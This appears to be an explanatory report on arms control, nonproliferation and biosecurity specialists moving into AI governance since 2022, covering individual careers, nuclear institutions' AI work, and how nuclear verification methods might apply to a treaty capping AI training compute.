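# The movement of arms control and biosecurity experts into AI governance

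## What do these specialists do, and what counts as moving into AI governance?

Since about 2022, people who built careers in controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have taken up work on artificial intelligence. They come from arms control verification, nuclear nonproliferation, export controls and biosecurity. Some now help decide which AI chips may leave the United States. Others test AI models for signs that they would help someone make a weapon, or work out how rival governments could check each other's promises about AI. People disagree about whether AI needed these specialists and whether their old fields could spare them. The disagreement is harder to settle because "moving into AI" can mean anything from joining a new employer to taking part in a two-day workshop.

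Arms control means agreements between states that limit weapons, their testing or their use. Nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states or groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The two involve different daily work, although *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats nonproliferation as one type of arms control.

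### Four kinds of specialist

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and his co-author James McKeon write that nuclear verification has two main forms, which AI writers tend to conflate. One is used to check that a single state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and the other to check that states are keeping agreements with each other to limit their weapons.

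The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the first kind of work. Its checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons are called safeguards, and they cover 192 states, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and how its facilities are laid out, and inspectors then go and check. An IAEA article, apparently from about 2016, describes inspectors at the edge of a reactor's spent fuel pond, looking through a special viewer for the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. They are checking whether the pond, which can hold thousands of fuel assemblies, contains as much fuel as the operator reported. A full inventory of a large plant can take ten inspectors two weeks.

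Inspectors put seals on material and machinery and check them when they return, and cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors also collect environmental samples, which laboratory staff analyse without knowing where they came from, according to another IAEA article. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals for 2025.

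Verification between states has no standard form because the parties negotiate it each time. It can be very intrusive. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did much the same in Utah. Verification can also be done entirely at a distance, as with the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

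A nonproliferation analyst mostly works at a desk, looking for discrepancies in records. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows an analyst who starts by asking whether a country has traded anything relevant to safeguards. She compares the state's own declarations with customs statistics and international trade databases, checking quantities, dates, addresses and the names of buyers and sellers. She regularly looks at trade in uranium and reactor parts, and considers lasers, carbon fibre and pressure sensors case by case because they have many innocent uses. If she finds an outlier, the agency can question the state or send inspectors.

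Analysts outside government do related work with public material. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers found sites in China with room for 320 new missile silos in 2021. They had noticed that builders were covering the silos with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts, and then searched satellite images for more domes. People also move between these jobs. Open Nuclear Network's *Marcy R. Fowler* describes a specialist who spent nearly a decade at the IAEA as both a trade analyst and a designated inspector.

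Export controls are rules requiring a government licence before sensitive goods, software or know-how go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the main licensing office for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its staff maintain lists of controlled items and suspect buyers, and decide on licence applications. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the fixed steps they follow. BIS has nine days for an initial review and may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to one committee and, if necessary, a second. BIS must settle the case or send it to the president within 90 days. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, names the other reviewers as the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each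 of which makes an independent recommendation.

Export control officers stationed abroad check whether the buyer is real and whether the goods arrived. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts for them, in places such as Dubai, Singapore and Beijing. They visit companies before BIS grants a licence and again after shipment. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 such end-use checks in 73 countries, of which only 54 took place before shipment. The same report puts licence applications in calendar 2025 at about 30,500, a large number for a bureau whose licensing and policy branch, by GAO's count, had 218 posts in 2024, one more than in 2013.

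Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to deliberate or accidental releases of dangerous biological agents. Much of it is unglamorous laboratory practice. APHL's *Biosafety Professional Competency-Based Position Description Template* (2025), a model job description, calls for a written risk assessment before any work with biological materials. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an officer with 28 years' experience recalls going to campus just after Christmas 2009 to count vials of anthrax because a local woman had contracted it. Every vial was there, and investigators traced the infection to untreated animal hides on imported drums. The officer also had to know which motors kept the high-containment laboratory under negative pressure, and how to question a researcher who had left part of a plague project off a form.

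A newer branch of the field deals with companies that make DNA to order. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists these companies' tasks under the US framework of the time, including screening orders for dangerous sequences, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records. This was voluntary for years, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the move towards binding rules. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy only from approved suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. A Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), says the policy has a 340-day phase-in. It also quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt on the exemption for pieces shorter than 50 base pairs, which a determined person could order from several firms and join together. The policy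 doesn't cover researchers without federal money, and in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI asks Congress to close that gap.

### AI governance and its employers

AI governance means the laws, agreements, company rules and institutions that direct how people build and use AI, and also the work of designing and applying them. Much of the field has nothing to do with weapons. For example, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits from 2029. The other sets criteria for "verification organizations", which would assess compliance with state law, whereas verification in arms control can mean x-raying a rival's missile containers.

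The part of AI governance that draws weapons specialists is narrower and includes controls on AI chips, company tests of whether frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) could help with weapons, and proposals for treaties. In one example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a treaty might require states to verify that developers release powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security and judged them manageable.

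Four kinds of employer do most of the hiring. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI need people who understand how their models could be misused. Governments have set up their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Think tanks and other nonprofits write much of the policy analysis, and international bodies such as the UN Institute for Disarmament Research bring states together. These employers also work together. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how several organisations could jointly inspect code and then run it on data that each wanted to keep private.

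Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that some leading AI companies have begun hiring staff to think about the security consequences of their models, but that the pool of qualified people is "shallow" and competition for them is strong. All three have ties to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, so they know the pool from the side that supplies candidates, though they give no figures.

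### Five things that people call moving

Suppose that an IAEA inspector resigns and joins an AI company to test models. That is a full move, meaning a change of job after which a person works mainly on AI. It can cause a drain, which is a loss of work in the old field that would not have occurred without the movement into AI. There is no drain if she was about to retire anyway. Otherwise, its size depends on who replaces her. According to an IAEA article from about 2016, the agency received about 250 applications a year for 15 to 25 inspector jobs. An employer in that position will probably fill the vacancy, but it must then train the recruit for five or six months, and it still loses the inspector's years of experience.

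A missile analyst at a think tank who keeps her title and office but starts giving two days a week to AI has a widened portfolio. Her old field may lose those two days, or it may lose nothing if the AI project pays for a colleague to cover them. The effect also depends on what she works on. A 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) drew on papers by two nuclear policy fellows for an event on AI and nuclear risk, including the use of AI in nuclear command systems. That work is hard to count as a loss to nuclear policy.

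A licensing officer who spends a year on loan to a government AI institute and then returns has taken a temporary posting. If her office doesn't fill her post while she is away, arms control loses a year of her work, though she may come back knowing more about chips. If she never returns, she has made a full move. Very short postings take little time away from arms control. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) presents work from a research sprint in April 2026 at which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days on AI governance. Even if they would have spent all of that time on arms control, the total is about 120 working days, or roughly half a year of one person's time.

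People who enter AI governance at the start of their careers are hard to count as having moved. A microbiology graduate who would have become a biosafety officer might instead take a fellowship in AI policy. Their career history would never show a move, but biosafety would have one person fewer than it otherwise would. This kind of loss is the hardest to detect, because it depends on what someone would have done, and it should do the most harm in fields that few young people are entering. Biosafety looks vulnerable. According to the officer's account in Issues in Science and Technology, the profession has only a few thousand people in the United States, an estimated 54% of them over 50. The account also cites a survey suggesting that there are six times as many officers over 70 as under 30.

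In the last case, AI researchers borrow methods from arms control, but no specialist changes fields. For example, a computer scientist with no arms control background might study missile treaties and then design a seal for AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a Stanford study, is an example of such borrowing. It examines three types of nuclear agreement for what they imply about AI. Borrowing takes no experts away from nuclear work, apart from the hours they spend answering questions. But it makes the migration look bigger than it is, because a paper on AI can discuss safeguards and inspections at length without any former inspector having worked on it.

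### From the chip controls to the calls for pacing

Some of this work began before 2022. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by advocates of the technology, dates the start of AI verification work to the month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The CNAS study of arms control for military AI appeared in the same month as the American chip controls, so the work behind it must have begun earlier. The pace of work increased after that month.

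- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- April 2023: Baker publishes his lessons from nuclear verification for AI treaties.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) follow.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the previous administration's worldwide framework for AI chip exports, and issues new guidance against the diversion of chips.
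- July 2025: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out options for checking compliance with AI agreements.
- 5 February 2026: New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expires without a replacement.
- April 2026: The James Martin Center brings more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California, to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons.
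- May 2026: The review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty fails to agree on a final document. Negotiators had already struck all mention of AI from the draft, as Shaw and colleagues note.
- 28 July 2026: Staff from the major AI developers ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for pacing the most advanced AI work. The same month, Panda and McKeon offer AI readers their lessons from nuclear verification.

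## How did arms control specialists come to work on AI?

Marina Favaro left arms control research for the AI company Anthropic in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She is the clearest example of a full move among the arms control specialists who now appear in debates about AI. Several others moved before 2022 or never moved. The bigger change has probably happened inside nuclear policy institutions, where people stayed in their jobs and added AI to their existing work.

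### From Hamburg to Anthropic

Favaro worked on space security, cybersecurity and defence innovation as an analyst at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. From 2020 to 2021 she ran the emerging technologies programme at BASIC, a British think tank. Its website lists her as a former nuclear policy analyst. She then held two research posts at once, at King's College London and at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy. According to a biography from that period on the website of the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, she studied the impact of emerging technologies on arms control.

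The evidence for the Anthropic job is weaker than for the earlier ones. *Marina Favaro*, an entry in the commercial staff directory The Org, lists her as a senior policy analyst. It also puts Anthropic's staff at between 11 and 50, so it is probably years out of date, and her role may have changed since. The earlier employers it lists match those on the official pages, which makes the rest of the entry somewhat more credible.

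She had studied what new technologies might do to international security, and had not been an inspector or a treaty negotiator. She used methods for anticipating change, such as scenario-building and the Delphi technique, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds and let them revise their answers. She has also studied applied data science. Moving to Anthropic was therefore a smaller change for her than it would have been for an IAEA inspector, because she could continue the same kind of research, now on one technology in particular. Arms control research lost her work on technology when she moved, at least until King's and Hamburg found someone else to do it.

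### Two careers at the United Nations

Amandeep Singh Gill was able to start working on AI while serving as a disarmament ambassador because AI had become a disarmament topic. He ran the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry from 2013 to 2016, then represented India at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiate weapons treaties. According to the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he helped set up a national task force on AI in 2017. He also chaired a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The group agreed on guiding principles in August 2018.

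He left soon afterwards. In 2018 and 2019 he directed the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, and in 2022 he became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Since January 2025 he has been special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, according to his official biography in the United Nations' *Who we are*. He also served on the UN's advisory body on AI.

This is a full move into AI only in a loose sense, because his office deals with all digital technology, of which AI is one part. It also happened too early to count as part of the movement after 2022, and he had been out of disarmament diplomacy for about four years by then.

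Renata Dwan also moved from disarmament to technology policy, but she had worked in disarmament only briefly. When the United Nations announced her appointment as director of its Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), she was the UN's chief of policy and best practices for peacekeeping, and she had worked on peace operations and emergencies in countries such as Haiti, Mali and Syria. She directed UNIDIR from 2018 to 2020 and was later special adviser to the UN technology envoy. According to the Doha Forum's *Dr. Renata Dwan*, she led support there for the Global Digital Compact, which heads of state approved in September 2024.

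Dwan now has fellowships at New York University and at Chatham House, the London institute where she was once deputy director, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Renata Dwan*. Of the five categories, a temporary posting comes closest to describing her move, although she had no arms control job to return to. Having UNIDIR on her CV is not reason enough to count her as a loss to arms control.

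UNIDIR itself now has staff who cover both subjects, so a specialist can work on AI while employed at a disarmament institute. Giacomo Persi Paoli heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. His recent work is on the governance of AI and cyber technologies, including their impact on arms control, according to his biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page.

### Keeping the nuclear job and adding AI

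Christina Krawec used to work at the IAEA and has since written about verifying AI agreements, but neither of her biographies indicates that she left the agency to work on AI. She founded and runs Earthnote, a consultancy that analyses satellite images and other open sources for clients such as think tanks and the US national laboratories. Her earlier employers also include Google, the US Department of Defense and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

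Christina Krawec's biography at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes her as a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, safeguards, AI policy and space. Her European Leadership Network biography is nearly the same, but lists "emerging technology" instead of AI policy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, her paper comparing the IAEA's tools with the needs of AI governance, lists her affiliations as Earthnote and ERA, a Cambridge organisation that runs fellowships in AI research.

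Her skills also apply to both subjects. Her FAS page features work on the growing capacity of data centres and on using satellite images to study nuclear technology. She has widened her portfolio, but she is a slightly awkward example because she works for her own firm rather than an institution in her old field.

James McKeon has moved less far. He has worked mostly in nuclear policy since 2014, when he held a fellowship at the Stimson Center in Washington, as the Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship's *James McKeon* confirms. The Org's *James McKeon* has him at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) from April 2019 to August 2024. He then joined the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, where he manages the nuclear security portfolio. (The Carnegie Endowment, where Ankit Panda works, is a different organisation.)

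AI does not appear in *James McKeon*, his official biography from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The closest thing in it is a mention of earlier NTI projects on "emerging technology and strategic stability". His main public link to AI is the essay on verification that he wrote with Panda in September 2026. He has a full-time nuclear job, so the essay widens his portfolio only very slightly. It could widen further, because Panda mentions in his introduction that McKeon is working on "a very exciting new project".

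Panda is still a senior fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, but he now lists the connection between nuclear weapons and AI among his research interests. Besides his essay with McKeon, he has written for *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with comparing the two technologies.

Much of the staff at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) had started working on AI by the end of 2023. The center's account of that work listed eleven people, and none of the job titles it gave mentioned AI (CNS, 2023). The director of its programme on chemical and biological weapons was assessing whether AI design tools could help someone create new toxins and pathogens. A research fellow was following North Korea's use of machine learning. The head of its Washington office was using the history of nonproliferation agreements to think about AI regulation.

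Less than a year after Favaro joined Anthropic, the center's staff had also begun talking to leading technology firms and regulators about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. They discussed how to evaluate whether models would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The talks gave specialists a way to work with AI companies without joining one.

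Students and early-career researchers can now come across arms control and AI governance at the same time, and may never have to choose between them. Wan and colleagues published results from an April 2026 sprint in which participants used arms control datasets from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala to look for lessons for AI governance.

### Nuclear command is a separate subject

Much of what nuclear institutions publish on AI concerns nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, links and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. Nuclear specialists ask whether AI would make leaders more or less likely to launch by mistake or in haste, which has long been the main danger. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), for example, starts from the current American programme to modernise these systems. Early-warning systems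 already use some automation to detect and track possible launches, and advances in AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

The governance of AI itself, which includes chip controls, model tests and proposed treaties, is a separate subject from the use of AI in nuclear launch warning. Without nuclear weapons, there would be no need for rules on AI in launch warning, but there would still be a need for rules for AI companies.

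People confuse what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age with how AI tools could reduce nuclear risks, partly because the same experts discuss both at the same meetings. On 10 February 2026, for example, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to discuss both topics.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) is most detailed on nuclear systems. Participants sorted the possible uses of AI in these systems into eight groups, including maintenance, weapons research, warning and the direction of forces. They thought using AI in research might be less risky, while using it to support leaders' decisions could present extreme risks. One panellist argued that delay can be useful in a crisis because slow diplomacy through human channels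 gives both sides time for restraint. A nuclear specialist would notice this benefit, but a software developer might miss it because developers usually try to remove delay.

FAS drew five policy options from the meeting. Three deal entirely with AI in nuclear systems. They would limit its role in launch decisions, create a special testing regime for it and favour its lower-risk uses. A fourth would improve the exchange of information between government, AI developers and nuclear experts. Only the fifth, on building norms step by step, is mainly about governing AI. The report warns against treating "AI and nuclear" as a single policy problem.

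The Arms Control Association, which publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*, leans even more towards nuclear command. Although Daryl Kimball writes in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that disarming AI and preventing nuclear war "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation", his worry is about commanders who have little time and must choose from options that an algorithm has produced, or who trust the machine over their own judgement.

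His proposed remedies also concern nuclear weapons. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control over any use of these weapons. He also wants them to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, and to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

The association's other recent work on AI has a similar focus. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. The association returned to human control in a July 2026 event, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, and a November 2026 feature, *AI and Nuclear Command*. A nuclear specialist can do this work without learning much about how AI companies operate, so it is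 not evidence that nuclear experts have left for a new field.

The James Martin Center has moved further into AI governance itself. Only one of the four headings in its 2023 account was about governing AI, and even that one included a report on 3D-printed weapons parts. At the time William Potter, the center's founder, was looking at AI as an aid to teaching nonproliferation. In July 2026, still at the center, he argued in an article with Shaw and a third author that AI laboratories have become powerful actors, able to alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

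### Reasons for joining in and for staying out

None of the biographies gives a motive for taking up AI. The public reasons come from essays and project papers written to persuade. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025), which the European Leadership Network published in April 2025, makes the most direct appeal to nuclear specialists.

Andrew Jones compares AI to nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses. AI could also make nuclear miscalculation more likely by speeding up decisions in a conflict. Rules for AI are largely voluntary and uncoordinated, and rivalry between states makes them harder to agree on. Jones argues that nuclear specialists know how to manage escalation and build norms between competitors. He also sees an opening for them because AI experts reportedly trust international and non-governmental organisations more than they trust companies.

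Jones makes fairly modest requests of his readers. He suggests that they explain nuclear risks to AI companies, help the companies improve their voluntary frameworks for preventing CBRN catastrophes, and invite company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic talks. They could do all this without resigning from their current jobs, although people could read the phrase "must help shape AI's future" in his title as a call for nuclear experts to do more. He also sees a parallel between controls on AI exports and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that promotes good practice in exporting nuclear technology.

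He concedes that no other weapon has the destructive power of nuclear weapons, and he calls the arguments against copying nuclear governance compelling: states do not control AI, it is harder to contain, and there are no reliable tools for verifying limits on it. He still argues that "the uniqueness of the challenge is not a reason for disengagement" but a reason to lead.

The first half of that answer is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because someone can give useful advice on a problem without being the right person to lead the work on it. Jones also credits global governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons, without considering how much deterrence or luck contributed. And he doesn't discuss which nuclear work his readers should drop to make time for AI. That omission looks worse now than it did in April 2025, when New START was still in force.

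Panda and McKeon make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They think that AI researchers are doing good technical work on verification but will struggle to turn it into "diplomatic agreement and durable institutions", and that nuclear experience can help them do that.

People at the FAS meeting said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules for them, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations or how leaders decide in a crisis. Several speakers called this a translation problem. It is a good reason for AI companies to consult nuclear specialists, at least where militaries might use their models, but a weaker reason for nuclear specialists to work on AI in general.

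Money may also have played a part. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the FAS meeting and the report on it. The James Martin Center said in 2023 that the scope of its AI work would depend on outside research funding. This doesn't show that anyone took up AI for the money, but it does mean that the amount of AI work at a nuclear institution partly reflects what funders want, not only what its staff think is most important.

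Perry World House (2026), a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November with nearly the opposite aim to Jones's. Its researchers are taking up AI as a way to continue their work on nuclear weapons and rescue nuclear diplomacy. After this year's treaty failures, they doubt that the old model of arms control between two superpowers can suit a world with three. But concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation between governments, and they hope that nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on it, with measures that Beijing as well as Washington might accept.

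They consider two obvious objections, that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up and that private companies build most of it. They reply to the first that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so the pace of AI research matters less than it seems. They reply to the second that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than the details of a secret weapons programme. These replies are reasonable, but the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference failed even after negotiators had dropped AI from the draft, which gives some cause for doubt.

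Other specialists doubt that arms control thinking belongs in AI policy at all. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the US and Chinese governments both made a "category error" in their 2025 statements on AI by treating it as a class of weapons that states can count and limit. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and argues that the real contest is over industrial inputs. The analysis also suggests that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in models and hardware.

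This is a serious objection to limiting AI models the way a treaty limits missiles. It is a much weaker objection to the work of nuclear command specialists, who want to keep people in control of nuclear weapons and don't need to count AI systems to do that.

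## Does experience of nuclear verification carry over to AI agreements?

Some experience of nuclear verification carries over to AI agreements. Anyone who wants states to limit AI has to count something and then convince a suspicious rival that the count is right, which nuclear inspectors and negotiators have been doing for more than 50 years. Their experience is most useful for writing rules and getting inspectors access to sites, and least useful for finding out what a computer has been doing.

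Public figures compared AI governance with nuclear governance early on. According to a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These proposals were quite different because the commission, unlike the IAEA, regulates power plants inside one country.

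### Two nuclear models

Panda and McKeon think AI writers similarly confuse safeguards with checks between states. Safeguards inspectors work for an international agency and must detect a diversion of nuclear material in time for other governments to react. AI writers usually apply this approach to the chips that companies use to train and run their models. Under an arms limitation treaty, by contrast, both parties keep some weapons and the inspectors work for the rival government.

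An AI treaty would probably need parts of both arms limitation treaties and nuclear safeguards. The United States and China would not be giving up AI, so their political bargain would look like an arms limitation treaty. But the inspections would be much closer to safeguards, because inspectors would spend their time in commercial buildings, checking stocks of equipment with many innocent uses.

It also matters who would deal with a violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA can't punish anyone itself. Its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there, so an "IAEA for AI" that caught either of them cheating could expect little help from the Council. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, disputes went to a joint commission of diplomats, military officials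 and technical experts from the two sides. The commission worked by consensus and helped settle several disputes, but it could not make Russia resume inspections after 2022.

### A worked example: capping training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody on their territory may train a model using more than, say, 10^27 calculations. Daley (2026) examines a weaker agreement in *Proving the Negative*, in which each side declares its largest training runs in advance but may still carry them out. Both agreements would involve many of the same checks.

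The negotiators would first have to define a training run. Developers train models in stages, and can save a model and resume training later. If the treaty counted each stage separately, a company could complete three stages, each at 40% of the cap, and reach 120% without breaking a rule. The treaty would therefore have to count all the computation that goes into one model, and specify whether that includes the computation an older model uses to produce training data. Treaty negotiators are familiar with problems like this, and Panda and McKeon call definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

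Each state would then declare its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and its planned training runs. This has a good precedent. Baker notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, check the layout of the building and put seals on equipment. All of this has a nuclear precedent. They could also use the count to work out how much training a site was capable of:

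calculations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second and running at 40% of that, would take about 290 days to reach the cap. A hidden site with 10,000 such chips would take almost eight years, so inspectors could worry less about small sites. But a million chips would take only 29 days, so a company could start and finish a banned run between two quarterly inspections. A safeguards specialist would know how to reason about this, because the IAEA also has to work out how much material a cheat would need and how quickly inspectors must detect the cheating.

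Counting chips doesn't show how they have been used, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem that missile inspectors faced. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from the outside, but the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Banned and permitted training runs both use electricity and give off heat, so detecting either sign would not show which kind of run was under way.

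The parties would therefore need records from the chips themselves. Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to provide evidence of how it had been used. In one version, each chip would log its work and sign the log with a secret key, so that inspectors could detect later changes. Inspectors could also pick a short part of a declared run and ask for it to be repeated, to check whether the result matched the log. Chip engineers would have to build most of this. China would have to trust a reporting device on chips designed by an American company, a difficulty that arms control specialists would recognise. Baker lists checks on the equipment itself among nuclear inspectors' defences against deception.

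Inspectors would also have to avoid learning too much. A company would want to protect its code, training data, customer information and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government would want to hide any military work. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other side's weaknesses. The established answer is managed access, in which the host admits inspectors on agreed terms and can keep some things hidden.

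Cryptographers offer another answer. According to Lawfare, one party can run agreed code on its private data and hand over only the result and proof that it used the right code and data. This should reveal less than a human inspector would see, but it can't detect a training run on undeclared chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, pair each method they describe with ways to evade it, which is a sensible habit. For the imaginary cap, the main possibilities might look like this:

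| How a state might cheat | What might catch it | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Build a secret data centre | Satellite images, signs of heavy power use, intelligence tips | Nuclear verification |
| Keep some chips out of the first declaration | Factory and sales records, stock checks | Nuclear accounting, adapted to chips |
| Split one run into several | A definition that adds up linked runs, and chip logs that show the links | Treaty drafting and chip engineering |
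| Pass off training as customer use | Signed chip logs, repeats of sample stretches | Chip engineering and cryptography |
| Rent chips in a third country | Records from that country's cloud companies | Domestic law and cooperation with other states |

Secret sites have also been the hardest problem for nuclear inspectors. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Large data centres should be easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites, and assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the big data centres are. For the rest, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking chips from the factory onwards, with inspectors and cameras at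 the factories and a written record of every transfer. That would work better for new chips than for those already sold.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

Even with all these checks in place, someone would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept. Daley's example is the test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

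The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *We need AI treaties* attributes nuclear nonproliferation largely to technology, because adversaries couldn't trust each other's promises until they could check them. Panda and McKeon agree that the available technology has limited what inspectors could do, but they think the main obstacles have been political.

The history of test bans partly supports both views. Better seismology in 1963 might have reduced the need to argue about inspections. But the comprehensive test ban has still not entered into force, even though its network of about 300 monitoring stations has had no known major failures. An AI treaty could also fail to enter into force, even if engineers had solved every problem in the table.

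### Lessons from the nuclear record

Baker studied three types of agreement, namely nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. For each type, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did fail. The older IAEA safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

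This is encouraging, although undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in the record. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority in AI verification would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be about the same as for nuclear safeguards, or lower.

He says that, to prepare, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could expand when the politics allowed. Nuclear verification grew this way. The IAEA checked research reactors before it checked all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

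Baker's optimism depends on solving the chip problem, which nuclear specialists know least about. It also applies only to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and would be less justified if developers could get round the rules by using ordinary chips.

Krawec asks a more practical question. She takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in AI governance. For each tool she considers how complex it would be to build, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She discusses three of them in detail:

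- She rates a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their countries.
- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and could add more about misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming.
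- A full list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

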